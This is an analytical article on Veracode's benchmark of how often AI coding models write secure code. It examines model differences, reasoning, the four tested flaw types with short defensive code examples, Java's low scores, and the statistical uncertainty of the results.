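Results for individual companies are similar. In Veracode's October 2025 list, xAI's coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and its general model, Grok 4, both scored 55%. On the July 2026 leaderboard, OpenAI's coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored lower than its general model, GPT-5.5. GPT-5.3-Codex most likely scored 62%, the same as Claude Opus 4.8, though eSecurity Planet's wording is slightly unclear. GPT-5.5 is also newer, so the difference may not be due to specialisation.

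The result isn't very surprising, because training for programming mostly rewards code that does what the user asked, and a database query built by pasting in user input works for ordinary input. More training of this kind should improve the syntax pass rate and the share of programs that work. It would improve security only if the developer also rewarded secure choices or trained the model on unusually careful code.

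The distinction between the two groups has also become less useful. The best general-purpose models are now among the main tools for professional programming, so the label no longer means that a company has neglected code. Vonk, for example, builds a website with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, using the general-purpose model Claude Opus 5.5.

Veracode's data suggest that a model's coding label is almost useless for predicting how secure its unaided code will be. Veracode slightly overstates its findings when it concludes that developers who choose coding-optimised tools ship vulnerable code at the same rate as everyone else, since it tested only the raw models.

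### Do reasoning models do better?

Reasoning is the only general model feature that Veracode found helpful in July 2026. Reasoning models averaged 56% and other models 51%. For a typical model, that difference is four tasks out of 80, so the benefit is real but modest if the averages are representative.

Reasoning and non-reasoning models also differ in age and developer, which makes the comparison less clear. Reasoning models are fairly recent, so if Veracode's averages go back to 2023, the non-reasoning group contains many more old models. This probably doesn't matter much, because scores changed so little between 2023 and 2025. The mix of companies is a bigger concern. OpenAI has released many reasoning models and has done unusually well, so part of the apparent benefit of reasoning may instead reflect which company made the models.

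The most striking evidence comes from the GPT-5 family. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored 70%, while GPT-5-chat, which answers without reasoning first, scored 52%. The 18-point gap equals about 14 tasks, and OpenAI released both models on the same day. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, which also reason, scored 72% and 65%. Veracode noted that GPT-5-chat was the only GPT-5 model to score below average.

But reasoning hadn't made any difference in OpenAI's previous generation. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason, and o4 Mini, which does, came out two days apart in April 2025, and both scored 59%. So did o4 Mini High, which is o4 Mini set to reason for longer. If reasoning reliably made code safer, we would expect o4 Mini to score higher than GPT-4.1, and o4 Mini High to score higher than both.

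Reasoning models from other companies didn't do especially well either. Grok 4 scored 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%, about the same as GPT-4.1. The Claude models on the list scored 49–53%, but they could answer with or without extended reasoning, and Veracode doesn't say which setting it used, so it's unclear whether those scores reflect reasoning.

GPT-5's reasoning therefore seems to be more useful for security than the reasoning of earlier models. Veracode offers two main explanations, one based on reasoning itself and the other on how OpenAI trained its models.

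### Why did GPT-5 do so well?

Veracode's first explanation is that reasoning works like an internal code review. A model without reasoning has to write the code straight away, and if it starts building a query by joining pieces of text, it is likely to finish it that way. A reasoning model can draft the query in its intermediate text, detect that the user's input goes straight into it, and switch to a parameterised query before answering.

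This explanation fits the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat and the five-point average advantage of reasoning models, but it fits o4 Mini badly. That model may plausibly have been a weaker reviewer, or may have used its reasoning to check whether the code worked. A review helps security only if the model looks for security flaws, and the prompt in this test doesn't mention security. If either reason is right, reasoning is not enough by itself, and the model also needs a tendency to think about security without being asked.

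The other explanation is that OpenAI trained its models with security in mind. The GPT-5 model card, in which OpenAI describes the model's abilities and risks, includes results from capture-the-flag challenges, where the model has to break into software to find a hidden piece of text. Veracode infers from this that OpenAI saw breaking into software as an important skill and probably trained for it. Veracode says other companies had put less emphasis on such abilities and had often taught their models to refuse questions about attacks.

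Publishing a test result doesn't show that a company trained its model to do well on the test, since companies also run such tests to find out whether a model is dangerous. And if security training had improved the whole GPT-5 family, GPT-5-chat should have benefited too, but it scored 7 points lower than GPT-4.1.

Veracode addresses the second problem by suggesting that the training specifically shaped how the models reason. OpenAI might have used examples of models reasoning well about security, or a selection of high-quality code. This would explain why GPT-5 did well, why GPT-5-chat didn't, and why o4 Mini gained nothing from reasoning. This explanation fits the scores best, but Veracode proposed it after seeing the scores and has no direct evidence of what OpenAI's training examples contained.

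Later results count against a simple link between hacking skill and safe code. Veracode compared its own scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the results that OpenAI published for the same models on tests of cybersecurity skill:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 45.8% | 71.2% |
| ExploitBench | 47.9% | 73.5% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 88.1% | 96.7% |
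| Veracode's security pass rate | 68% | 70% |

The newer model was far better at finding and exploiting flaws, but only slightly better at avoiding them in its own code. If training for attacks had caused GPT-5's high score, a much larger improvement in attacking should have produced more than two extra safe answers. But the benefit may already have run out by GPT-5.5, with the remaining failures mostly of a kind that knowing about attacks doesn't help prevent.

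Veracode interprets the GPT-5.6 Sol result as showing that a model can identify a pattern as insecure and still use it when nobody mentions security. Sol may now default to somewhat safer patterns, particularly in Python, without having become better at reasoning about security in general. Many dangerous choices in Python are short and easy to recognise, such as the `eval` function, which runs text as code, so a developer could discourage them with a fairly small set of rules. Veracode adds that companies have started to build security into their coding products. Claude Code, for example, has a command that reviews code for flaws such as SQL injection. But Veracode acknowledges that this doesn't explain why Sol improved in Python.

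Veracode's data can't separate the effects of reasoning and training on GPT-5's high score. OpenAI's o4 Mini and o4 Mini High differ only in the amount of reasoning, but both predate GPT-5, so comparing them can't show what GPT-5's training added. GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat differ in whether they reason, but OpenAI also trained them for different uses. GPT-5 and o4 Mini both reason, but differ in almost everything else. Anthropic's later rise in scores doesn't separate the two effects either, since Opus 5.5 may differ from Opus 4.1 in training, size and the amount of reasoning Veracode allowed.

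A better experiment wouldn't be difficult, because OpenAI lets anyone download the gpt-oss models and set how much they reason. A researcher could run all 80 tasks many times at each setting, with everything else unchanged. If the security pass rate rose steadily with more reasoning, that would support the idea of an internal review. If it stayed the same, as it did from o4 Mini to o4 Mini High, the difference between gpt-oss and its competitors would more likely come from training. Outsiders would find it harder to test the effect of security training, because they would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in their security examples, then compare both with reasoning on and off.

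## Which vulnerability types fare worst, and why?

Results depend far more on the type of flaw than on a model's size, speciality or developer. On average, models avoid weak cryptography and SQL injection in more than 80% of tasks, but cross-site scripting (XSS) and log injection in fewer than 20%. Veracode first published averages by flaw in July 2025 and updated them in spring 2026 and again in a July 2026 blog post. The October 2026 figures come from Vonk.

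| Flaw | July 2025 | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 85.6% | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 80.4% | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | 13.5% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | 12.0% | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

In July 2026, the average model wrote safe code in about 17 of the 20 tasks each for cryptography and SQL injection, but in only three of 20 for XSS and two of 20 for log injection.

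For October 2025, Veracode described only the trends. Newer models were slightly better at avoiding SQL injection, possibly because recent training data contains fewer injectable queries, but no better at avoiding the other three flaws. In the first report, Veracode thought newer models were worse than older ones at avoiding XSS and log injection, but the later averages don't show a decline.

These averages probably include many older models, so current models may score higher on the two weak types. In August 2026, Veracode reported XSS pass rates of 50% for GPT-5.5 and 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol, three to four times the July average. It gave neither model a score for log injection, but called log injection "a pronounced weakness" in Sol.

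### Why do so many models score about 50%?

Suppose a model always avoids weak cryptography and SQL injection, and never avoids XSS or log injection. Since each flaw has the same number of tasks, its security pass rate is exactly 50%:

(20 + 20 + 0 + 0) / 80 = 50%

Many real models score close to this. On Veracode's July 2026 leaderboard, six of the 11 models scored between 50% and 53%, or 40 to 42 safe answers. On the October 2025 list, nine of the 20 models scored between 49% and 53%.

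The averages by flaw suggest that a typical model is fairly reliable when it writes a database query and very unreliable when it writes a user's text into a web page. An overall score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that every piece of code is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

Few models are likely to match the 50% pattern exactly. The July averages still give 17.4 + 16.6 + 3 + 2.4 = 39.4 safe answers, or 49%, because the failures on the two strong types nearly cancel the passes on the two weak ones. Veracode hasn't published scores by flaw for most individual models, so readers can't check how many models in the cluster follow the pattern closely.

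SQL injection and cryptography make up 40 of the 80 tasks, so a model that scores above 50% must have passed some XSS or log injection tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 68%, or 54 safe answers, so it passed at least 14 tasks of those two weaker types. Ten of those were XSS tasks, so it passed at least four log injection tasks, or 20%. The October leaders scored 73%, so they must have passed at least about 18 of the 40 tasks on the weaker types, assuming Veracode still used the 80-task design.

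GPT-5.6 Sol gave 56 safe answers, two more than GPT-5.5. This net improvement came entirely from XSS, where it passed two more tasks. On the other three flaws combined, each model gave 44 safe answers out of 60.

Future gains will also have to come mostly from the vulnerability types that models handle worst. If every model stopped using weak cryptography and writing queries open to injection, the average pass rate across the four flaws would rise by only about seven points.

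### Cross-site scripting in code

An online shop might use this line of JavaScript to display a customer's review:

```javascript
reviewBox.innerHTML = review;
```

Assigning text to `innerHTML` makes the browser read it as HTML, the language of web pages. If the customer wrote "Nice shoes", the page displays "Nice shoes". But an attacker could submit this as a review:

```html
<img src="x" onerror="alert('Hello')">
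```

This makes the browser try to load an image from the address `x` and run a piece of JavaScript if that fails. There is no image at that address, so the code runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page. Here it only opens a message box, but other code in its place could do almost anything the visitor can do on the site.

A programmer who tested the page might easily miss the problem. The most obvious attack is to submit a review containing a `<script>` tag, but browsers don't run scripts that a page inserts through `innerHTML`, so the page would look safe until someone tried the image version.

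To repair the line, the programmer changes one word:

```javascript
reviewBox.textContent = review;
```

Visitors now see the attacker's HTML tag as ordinary text, and nothing runs. If the server builds the page, the equivalent repair is to encode the review first. In Python this could be:

```python
page = "<p>" + html.escape(review) + "</p>"
```

The attacker's `<` becomes `&lt;`, so again nothing runs.

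### Log injection in code

Programs keep logs so that their operators can find out later what happened. A website might record failed logins like this:

```python
logging.info("Login failed for " + username)
```

Suppose someone tries to log in with a username that contains a line break, followed by text that imitates a log entry. The log would then contain these two lines:

```
2026-07-28 09:14:57 INFO Login failed for jansen
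2026-07-28 09:14:58 INFO Login succeeded for admin
```

The program wrote the first line as intended. The second line is part of the username, and no administrator logged in. Someone investigating a break-in couldn't easily tell the two lines apart. The text box on a login page normally doesn't accept line breaks, but an attacker can send the request directly to the server.

The repair is again short:

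```python
logging.info("Login failed for " + repr(username))
```

The whole username now stays on one line, and the forgery is obvious:

```
2026-07-28 09:14:57 INFO Login failed for 'jansen\n2026-07-28 09:14:58 INFO Login succeeded for admin'
```

### Weak cryptography in code

The cryptography tasks depend on which algorithm the model picks. A program might need a hash of a contract, a short fingerprint that should change if anyone alters the text:

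```python
hashlib.md5(contract).hexdigest()
hashlib.sha256(contract).hexdigest()
```

The first line uses MD5, an algorithm from the early 1990s. Researchers can construct two different documents with the same MD5 hash, so an attacker could get someone to approve one contract and then swap in the other. The second line uses SHA-256, a common replacement. DES, an older encryption algorithm, has a 56-bit key, short enough for an attacker to try every possible key. Its successor, AES, uses keys of at least 128 bits.

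Code can use an acceptable algorithm and still have weak cryptography. SHA-256 by itself is a poor way to store passwords, because it is so fast that an attacker with a stolen database can try billions of guesses. Programmers should use a deliberately slow algorithm such as Argon2. MITRE catalogues the use of fast password hashes separately, as CWE-916, so a model could probably make this mistake and still pass Veracode's test.

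### Why the four types divide

Veracode concludes that a model can avoid weak cryptography and SQL injection without extra context or security knowledge. SHA-256 is a better choice than MD5 for hashing a contract, wherever the contract came from, and a parameterised query is safe whoever supplied the input.

XSS and log injection are harder because the right code depends on where the data comes from. On a shop's website, a fixed heading that the designer wrote in HTML should go into the page as HTML, but a customer's review should not. The variables holding them could look identical inside a function.

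It also matters whether another part of the program has already made the data safe. If one function encodes the surname O'Brien for a web page and a second function encodes it again, the page shows `O&#x27;Brien`. Programmers therefore have to decide which part of the program should encode the text, rather than encoding it at every step.

The destination matters as well. A function might use a visitor's name twice:

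```python
page = "<p>Welcome, " + name + "</p>"
logging.info("New visitor: " + name)
```

The name needs different treatment in each line. `html.escape()` would protect the page, but it leaves line breaks in place, so someone could still forge a log entry. `repr()` escapes those line breaks, which would protect the log, but it leaves `<` in place, so someone could still put code into the page.

### Is tracing data really the problem?

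Veracode attributes the poor results on XSS and log injection mainly to the difficulty of following data through a program. In its first report, it said its own scanner often has to search large parts of an application to find out whether a variable contains user data, and also has to work out which functions call each other and which names refer to the same object in memory. Veracode thought language models were unlikely ever to do this directly, partly because they would have to take in so much code at once.

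By spring 2026, Veracode was calling this a fundamental limitation of current models' architecture. It argued that a model can recognise an injectable query because the training data contains many examples that people have flagged as unsafe. But a user's text might pass through several functions, be stored in a variable and be transformed before it reaches a page template in another file. A model would have to track the text the whole way to protect it. Veracode acknowledged that people find this hard too.

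Chris Wysopal, Veracode's co-founder and chief security evangelist, has made a similar argument. Strike Graph's *AI Coding Hype vs Reality*, an account of his talk on the first report's findings, lists data flows between functions among the things models handle poorly.

This may well be true of large applications, but Veracode's test can't show it, because each task consists of a single function. Veracode says this leaves models with "no way" of telling which variables need sanitising. If so, a model that could trace data perfectly would do no better than one that couldn't trace it at all, and the only dependable way to pass would be to sanitise anything of unknown origin by default.

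Veracode may have overstated how much information the models lack. If the XSS and log injection tasks resemble the printed user ID task, the models can see where the data comes from, and it travels only a few lines. Leaving it unprotected would be a real mistake, but avoiding that mistake wouldn't require searching a large application. GPT-5.6 Sol does well on tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, so it can almost certainly follow a value from one function into the next.

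So the low scores are poor evidence that models can't trace data. They are better evidence that models don't sanitise by default, and some of Veracode's other findings support this explanation:

- GPT-5.6 Sol passed 60% of the XSS tasks, using the same test design in which the average model passed 15%. The tasks therefore contain enough information for a model to write safe code in most cases, even if it has to do so out of caution.
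- Veracode found that models sanitised data only occasionally, often because a variable had a familiar name such as `username`. A model that traced the data would respond to where a value came from and not to what the programmer had called it.
- Scores for XSS have started to rise while scores for log injection have barely moved. Both flaws require the same knowledge of where data comes from, so better tracing alone should have improved both.

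The last point isn't conclusive. A model might correctly trace a username to a visitor's input and still not treat the log entry as something that needs protecting. Many human programmers would do the same, and without a security instruction, little in the prompt would lead the model to do otherwise. The scores would be the same as if the model had failed to trace the input.

Veracode could fairly easily test whether a model traces data or just repeats familiar patterns by writing its tasks in pairs. Each pair would have two versions of the same function with identical variable names, but the text would come from a visitor in the first and be a fixed string in the second. A model that traces data would sanitise only the first version, while one that repeats familiar patterns would treat both the same way.

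### What did the October 2026 improvement show?

According to Vonk, Veracode explains the October rise in XSS scores as pattern recognition. The fix is nearly always one of a few familiar changes, such as using `textContent` instead of `innerHTML` or letting a template encode the text. Modern web frameworks encode text by default, so a model trained on enough recent code will produce the safe version more often.

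According to Vonk, Wysopal told TechTarget that models must be able to recognise user input and follow it to its destination, and that the XSS gains don't yet prove they can.

That seems right, but it weakens Veracode's argument from the spring, when it wrote that the data-flow analysis needed for XSS "remains beyond reach". If models can now avoid more XSS by recognising patterns, they didn't need that analysis to do better on this test.

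The newest models have probably improved on XSS by much more than three points. If the averages by flaw cover all of the roughly 180 models Veracode has tested, the 18 models in the October round must have averaged about 45% on XSS to raise the overall figure from 15% to 18%. The same calculation gives about 18% for log injection. Rounding in the published figures could change the XSS estimate by up to ten points and the log injection estimate by about five, but the XSS figure would still be higher. An XSS average of 45% would fit the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

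Log injection has improved little, even though Python has a safe function, `repr()`, that Veracode's scanner accepts. A model could put it around every variable it logs, usually with no drawback beyond a few extra quotation marks. Vonk therefore isn't quite right that a model has to follow the data through the whole application because there is no safe function to call.

A better explanation may be that training data contains few examples of code that sanitizes values where it logs them. Tutorials and ordinary programs mostly pass variables straight to the log. Even careful projects often do, because they configure their logging library to remove or encode line breaks centrally, which leaves hundreds of logging statements that look exactly like unsafe ones. Safe web code, by contrast, often has `textContent` or an encoder in the line itself, so a model would have more safe examples to learn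 from.

If so, developers could probably raise the log injection score with fairly simple training that rewards a model whenever it encodes what it logs. But a higher score wouldn't necessarily mean the model had become better at tracing data.

### How serious are the four flaws?

Veracode gives each type of flaw equal weight, but they differ a lot in how much damage they do.

SQL injection is usually the most dangerous of the four. An attacker doesn't have to trick anyone, and a single request can return a whole table of customer records. Depending on the database's settings, the attacker may also be able to change or delete them.

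XSS harms a site's visitors first. MITRE describes the most common version as theft of private information from cookies, small files kept by the browser that can include proof that a user has logged in. An attacker with that proof can often act as that user on the site, which MITRE notes is especially dangerous if the user is an administrator. Veracode rates XSS as high severity and names session theft and malware delivery as common threats.

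XSS is also extremely common. GCVE's *CWE-79*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 68,724 vulnerabilities under the general entry for XSS, which includes CWE-80, the basic form in Veracode's study. One of them, published in May 2026, affected the AI chat application LobeHub. The way it displayed messages allowed XSS, which an attacker could then use to run their own programs on someone else's machine (remote code execution).

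The danger of weak cryptography depends on what the program uses it for. MD5 is harmless for checking whether a file has changed by accident, but it is a serious problem if the program relies on it to detect deliberate forgery or protect passwords. To exploit the weakness, an attacker usually needs something else first, such as a stolen copy of the password database.

Log injection is normally the least serious. A forged entry can hide an intruder's tracks or mislead an investigator, but it doesn't give anyone access to the system. It gets worse if other software interprets the log. For example, if an administrator reads the log in a web page that doesn't encode the entries, an attacker can use a username to run code in the administrator's browser. (The notorious Log4Shell vulnerability of 2021 was a different flaw. The logging library Log4j treated certain text in log messages as an instruction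 to fetch and run code, and removing line breaks wouldn't have stopped it.)

Software outside the function often reduces the harm from the two weak types. React, a popular library for building web pages, encodes text by default, and programmers have to use a property called `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` to insert raw HTML. A website can also mark its login cookies so that scripts can't read them, though an attacker's script could still act on the site while the victim has the page open. Logging libraries that write each entry as JSON, a structured data format, turn line breaks into `\n` automatically. With such a library, the unsafe Python line above would do no harm, but a scanner that examined only the function would most likely still report it.

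Vonk's own website has examples of both kinds of protection. Its search page uses `textContent` everywhere except one place, where it uses `innerHTML` and relies on the search library to encode the text. This is safe only while the library does so, and Vonk points out that none of Veracode's tests would detect such an assumption. The part of the site that stores waitlist sign-ups never logs the visitor's address, and a separate check rejects any address with a line break. Vonk could rule out log injection there only by following the address through the program from start to finish.

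The differences in severity matter because some flaws are much more common than others. In the October averages by flaw, log injection, the mildest of the four, accounts for about 44% of all failures, XSS for 41%, SQL injection for 8%, and weak cryptography for 6%. Many of the log injection failures would be harmless in an application with a well-configured logger. The XSS failures are more worrying, particularly in code that builds web pages by hand.

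Even the 83.7% pass rate for SQL injection leaves about one query in six open to attack. These failures are the hardest to excuse, because the safe version of a query takes about as much typing as the unsafe one and works whatever the user enters.

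## Why does Java score half as well as the other languages?

Many of those unsafe queries were probably in Java. In every round with averages by language, models have passed about 30% of the Java tasks, roughly half their score in the other three languages.

| Snapshot | Python | C# | JavaScript | Java |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | 61.7% | 55.3% | 57.3% | 28.5% |
| Spring 2026 | 62% | 58% | 57% | 29% |
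| July 2026 | 63% | Not stated | Not stated | 30% |
| October 2026 | 57–64% | 57–64% | 57–64% | 31% |

The October figures come from Vonk, who gives only a range for the three better languages. The average over all four languages was 52.9%, so the middle one of those three must have scored about 60%.

Java also pulls the averages down noticeably. In July 2025 the four language scores averaged 51%, but without Java they would have averaged 58%.

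### Did Java improve?

In spring 2026 Veracode wrote that Java's score had remained "stubbornly low". In its July press release, it called Java the only language with a clear and consistent upward trend over the past year.

Both descriptions are defensible because the change was tiny. Java's average rose by 1.5 points between July 2025 and July 2026, or about 0.3 more safe answers per model on the 20 Java tasks. By October, the total gain was half an answer per model.

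It's unclear why Veracode sees a clear trend only in Java. C# gained almost three points between July 2025 and spring 2026, nearly twice as much as Java gained in the whole year. Veracode may have based this on its charts of scores by release date rather than on the averages. In its October 2025 update, Veracode had already reported that newer models were improving at both C# and Java, and suggested that AI companies were tuning their models for the languages large businesses use.

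The newest models have probably improved more on Java than the averages suggest. If the averages cover every model tested so far, the method used for XSS gives an estimate of about 40% on Java for the 18 models in the October 2026 round, though rounding could put that off by almost ten points either way.

GPT-5.5's results also suggest progress. It gave 54 safe answers in July, 14 of them in Python, which leaves 40 out of 60 for the other three languages. If it had passed only six Java tasks, like the average model, it would have needed 34 out of 40 in JavaScript and C#, or 85%, well above its 70% in Python. Its Java score was probably a good deal higher than 30%.

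### Java and SQL injection

Veracode was surprised in 2025 that many models did much worse in Java even on flaws they usually avoid, such as SQL injection. It gave no figure for this, and its public summaries report scores by language and by flaw, but not for each combination of the two. The separate averages still limit the range of possible combined scores.

In July 2026 the average model gave safe answers to six of the 20 Java tasks. Ten of the 20 concern SQL injection or weak cryptography, so the model must have failed at least four of those ten, even if all six safe answers were among them. Across all four languages, the average model failed about six of the 40 tasks on these two flaws. That leaves at most about two failures in the 30 tasks for the other three languages.

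By the same arithmetic, the Java pass rate for SQL injection is between 32% and 72%, compared with at least 87% in the other languages. For weak cryptography, it is between 48% and 88%, so Java may be no worse than average there.

These limits are approximate, because Veracode's averages by language are two or three points higher than its averages by flaw. They are precise enough to confirm Veracode's remark about SQL injection, but not to show whether models write unsafe Java queries occasionally or most of the time. Veracode could settle this by publishing the score for each of the 16 combinations of language and flaw.

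### Did models learn from old Java code?

Veracode attributes Java's low score to the old code that models learned from. Programmers have long used Java on servers, and the language predates the recognition of SQL injection as a vulnerability, so Veracode expects public Java code to contain more unsafe examples than public code in the other languages. The spring 2026 update adds that models fall back on these legacy patterns when writing Java.

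Java stands out for how many business applications programmers wrote in it around 2000, when they still commonly pasted user input into queries. Age alone can't explain its lower score, because Python is several years older, JavaScript appeared in the same year, and only C# is clearly younger.

A more specific version of the hypothesis also seems quite plausible. Modern Java applications often leave database queries to a framework such as Hibernate, which generates most of them safely. Public code that sends its own queries directly is therefore more likely to be old, or to come from tutorials and student exercises. A task that asks for such a query would make a model draw on the least secure part of its Java training data, even if most recent Java code is fairly safe.

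Poor examples may not fully explain Java's score, though. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares code by people and by models in Python, Java and C. In Python and Java, the models produced between 1.4 and 6.5 times as many vulnerable samples as people did. For serious flaws in Java, the ratio ranged from 1.6 for Qwen to 10.9 for the worst model. If models reproduced the average quality of human Java code, they should have been much closer to the human level and to each other. However, the result depends on which human code the comparison uses, and code from well-maintained projects would be a stricter standard than code from the internet as a whole.

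Veracode hasn't tested its hypothesis directly, but it could do so fairly easily. One way is to repeat the Java tasks in Kotlin, a language from the 2010s that can use the same database library. If models wrote safer queries in Kotlin, the age of the Java examples would be a likely reason. Another way is to write each Java task in two styles, one using recent Java features and one that looks 20 years old. A model that imitates legacy code should do worse on the old-looking version.

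By October, according to Vonk, Veracode had no conclusive explanation and compared Java to log injection, where progress stops because recognising patterns isn't enough. That comparison doesn't fit SQL injection well, because a safe query is as fixed a pattern in Java as it is in Python.

### Java's standard library

Java has long had a safe way to write queries. This is the unsafe version of the user ID query from Veracode's Python example:

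```java
Statement stmt = conn.createStatement();
ResultSet rs = stmt.executeQuery("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + userId);
```

And this is the safe version:

```java
PreparedStatement stmt = conn.prepareStatement("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?");
stmt.setString(1, userId);
ResultSet rs = stmt.executeQuery();
```

Java's standard library has included both `Statement` and the safer `PreparedStatement` since 1997, so a lack of alternatives doesn't explain why models write unsafe SQL queries in Java. But the safe version takes an extra line and a different class, whereas Python uses the same `execute` method for both kinds of query and C# uses the same command object.

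Java's standard library does lack an HTML encoder like Python's `html.escape()` or C#'s `WebUtility.HtmlEncode`, so programmers usually add one from another library. Without such a library, a model has to write its own code to encode a customer's review, and Veracode's scanner may not recognise that code. This could easily push Java's score for cross-site scripting close to zero. But models do badly on that flaw in every language, so a score near zero would not put Java far behind. By the same arithmetic as above, cross-site scripting and log injection together can explain at most about a third of the gap between Java and the other languages.

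The hashing library doesn't explain Java's low score, because a programmer chooses the algorithm by name and `MessageDigest.getInstance("SHA-256")` is as easy to write as the version with `"MD5"`. Encryption is easier to get wrong, because `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` normally selects a mode called ECB, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so leaves patterns visible. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026), a study of how models use Java's security libraries, lists an insecure mode among the common mistakes, alongside predictable keys and keys that are too short. Some scanners report ECB as weak cryptography even though AES itself is a strong algorithm. If Veracode's does too, a model could pick the right algorithm in Java and still fail the test.

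Java has other unsafe defaults that Veracode's tasks don't cover. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), which analysed only Java, notes that a model may write code that uses insecure default settings to read XML files if it has no information about how the application configures those settings.

### The Java tasks and the scanner

The way Veracode built the Java tasks could matter more than the library. In the printed Python task, the code given to the model already opens the database connection and creates the cursor, and only the query is missing. A close Java translation might leave the line `Statement stmt = conn.createStatement();` in place. A `Statement` can't accept values separately from the query, so to write a safe query the model would have to ignore it and create a `PreparedStatement`. If the file didn't already import that class, the model would also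 have to import it or write out its full name.

This would explain why Java does badly on SQL injection while C#, a similar language, doesn't. This is speculation, since Veracode has published only the Python task, but anyone with the five Java query tasks could check it in a few minutes. If the line is there, part of the Java result comes from Veracode's starting code.

The scanner may also miss more flaws in Python and JavaScript than in Java, which would make those two languages look safer, but this can't be the main reason for Java's low score. Data is easier to follow in Java because every variable has a declared type. C# has declared types too, and it scores almost twice as high as Java.

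Failures to compile don't explain the gap either. Java is strict about types and imports, but nearly all answers now compile, and Java still scores about 30%.

### Is Java last in other studies?

Other comparisons don't put Java last. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) used a test fairly similar to Veracode's. The researchers gave five models ten partly finished programs in each of four languages, collected ten answers to each, and looked for flaws with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool. One of them also checked all the answers by hand. JavaScript did worst with every model. Java came second with four of the five, and narrowly behind Python with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

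Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, asked three open models for complete programs in C, Java and Python, and also used CodeQL. Python was by far the worst. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compares five languages, but not Java.

| Study | Share of answers with a flaw, worst language first |
| --- | --- |
| Veracode, spring 2026 | Java 71%, JavaScript 43%, C# 42%, Python 38% |
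| Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues (average of five models) | JavaScript 87%, Java 76%, Python 68%, Go 49% |
| Cicalese and colleagues | Python 41%, Java 9%, C 1% |
| *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* | C, then Go and C++, then JavaScript and Python |

The studies' results also differ for other languages. Go is the safest language in one study and among the worst in another. The 1% for C is especially hard to believe, because C programmers must manage memory themselves and the language is notorious for the resulting flaws. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tihanyi and colleagues in which at least 62% of the C code from nine models was vulnerable.

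Different tasks and scanners probably explain much of the disagreement. Cicalese and colleagues attribute the differences between languages partly to how complex the programs were and how they were built. They could analyse only 87% of their Java programs, but all of their Python ones. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues had to write an extra script because CodeQL missed some flaws in Go. They also counted many kinds of flaw that Veracode doesn't test. In Java, the most common were passing unchecked user data to other software and writing passwords into the code, often placeholders such as `"dbpassword"`.

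Their results are also weak evidence against the legacy-code explanation. If old training data made models write unsafe Java queries almost everywhere, SQL injection should have been common in their Java results too. They don't name it among the common weaknesses in Java, though it made up 7.2% of the weaknesses they found in Python and 3.1% in JavaScript. They also print o4-mini's answer to a Java task designed to test for SQL injection, and it uses a `PreparedStatement` correctly.

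*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* compares languages more usefully, one flaw at a time. The vulnerability rate for log injection was close to the maximum in all five languages. Most other flaws depended on what each language's libraries do by default. Unsafe deserialisation happens when a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker may have altered. Its vulnerability rate was 80% in Python and zero in JavaScript, where the models used a loader that is safe by default. Python did better than JavaScript on code that evaluates a formula typed by a user, because Python's standard library can parse the formula first, while JavaScript answers mostly ran it directly.

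A language's overall score therefore depends heavily on which flaws the test includes. Veracode's Java result is a good reason to check database code that a model writes in Java. It is only weak evidence that switching to Python would make software safer.

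## How much weight can the 56% figure bear?

Each language comparison uses only 20 answers per model, and an overall score uses only 80. Veracode has described small differences as "within the margin of error" and, in a post on its community site, as "essentially noise", but it hasn't published a margin of error for any of its scores.

### Sampling error

Suppose a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks. If Veracode wrote a new set of similar tasks, the score would come out somewhat differently, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a single model with a score of 56%, the usual formula gives:

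standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.56 × 0.44 / 80) ≈ 0.055

The standard error is 5.5 percentage points, or between four and five tasks. A 95% range extends about twice that far in each direction, from 45% to 67%. For a score based on 20 tasks, such as GPT-5.5's 70% in Python, the standard error is about 10 points.

The formula slightly overstates the standard error here because it treats all 80 tasks as interchangeable. Veracode always uses 20 tasks per flaw, and the results within each flaw are fairly predictable. Accounting for this lowers the standard error to 3.9 points for a model that matches the July averages for the four flaws.

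The answers are also somewhat random, since a model can write a safe query on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. Veracode describes one completed function per task and doesn't mention repeated attempts. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues collected ten answers per task, which makes this randomness much less important.

Comparisons between two models can be more precise than either score, because both models get the same tasks, and any unusually hard tasks lower both scores. The comparison depends on how many tasks one model passed and the other failed, in each direction. Veracode doesn't publish results for individual tasks, but we can still work out the best case.

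In July, GPT-5.5 gave 54 safe answers, and the next two models, which eSecurity Planet lists at 62%, gave about 50 each. The strongest evidence that GPT-5.5 is better than either of them would be if it passed four tasks that the other model failed, and failed none that the other passed. But if the two models were equally good, each of those four tasks could have gone either way, and one model would win all four in one case out of eight. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than one time in 20.

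With five tasks the figure is one in 16, and with six it is one in 32. So no lead of fewer than six tasks, or 7.5 points, can meet the usual standard on this benchmark, however the individual tasks turned out. This has some consequences for the published comparisons:

- GPT-5.5's lead over the second-placed models in July could be chance, and so could GPT-5.6 Sol's two-point lead over GPT-5.5.
- Sol's 15-point gain in Python is three tasks, which chance would produce at least one time in four. Veracode warns that readers should interpret this gain narrowly, but still concludes that Sol chose safe Python code "materially more often".
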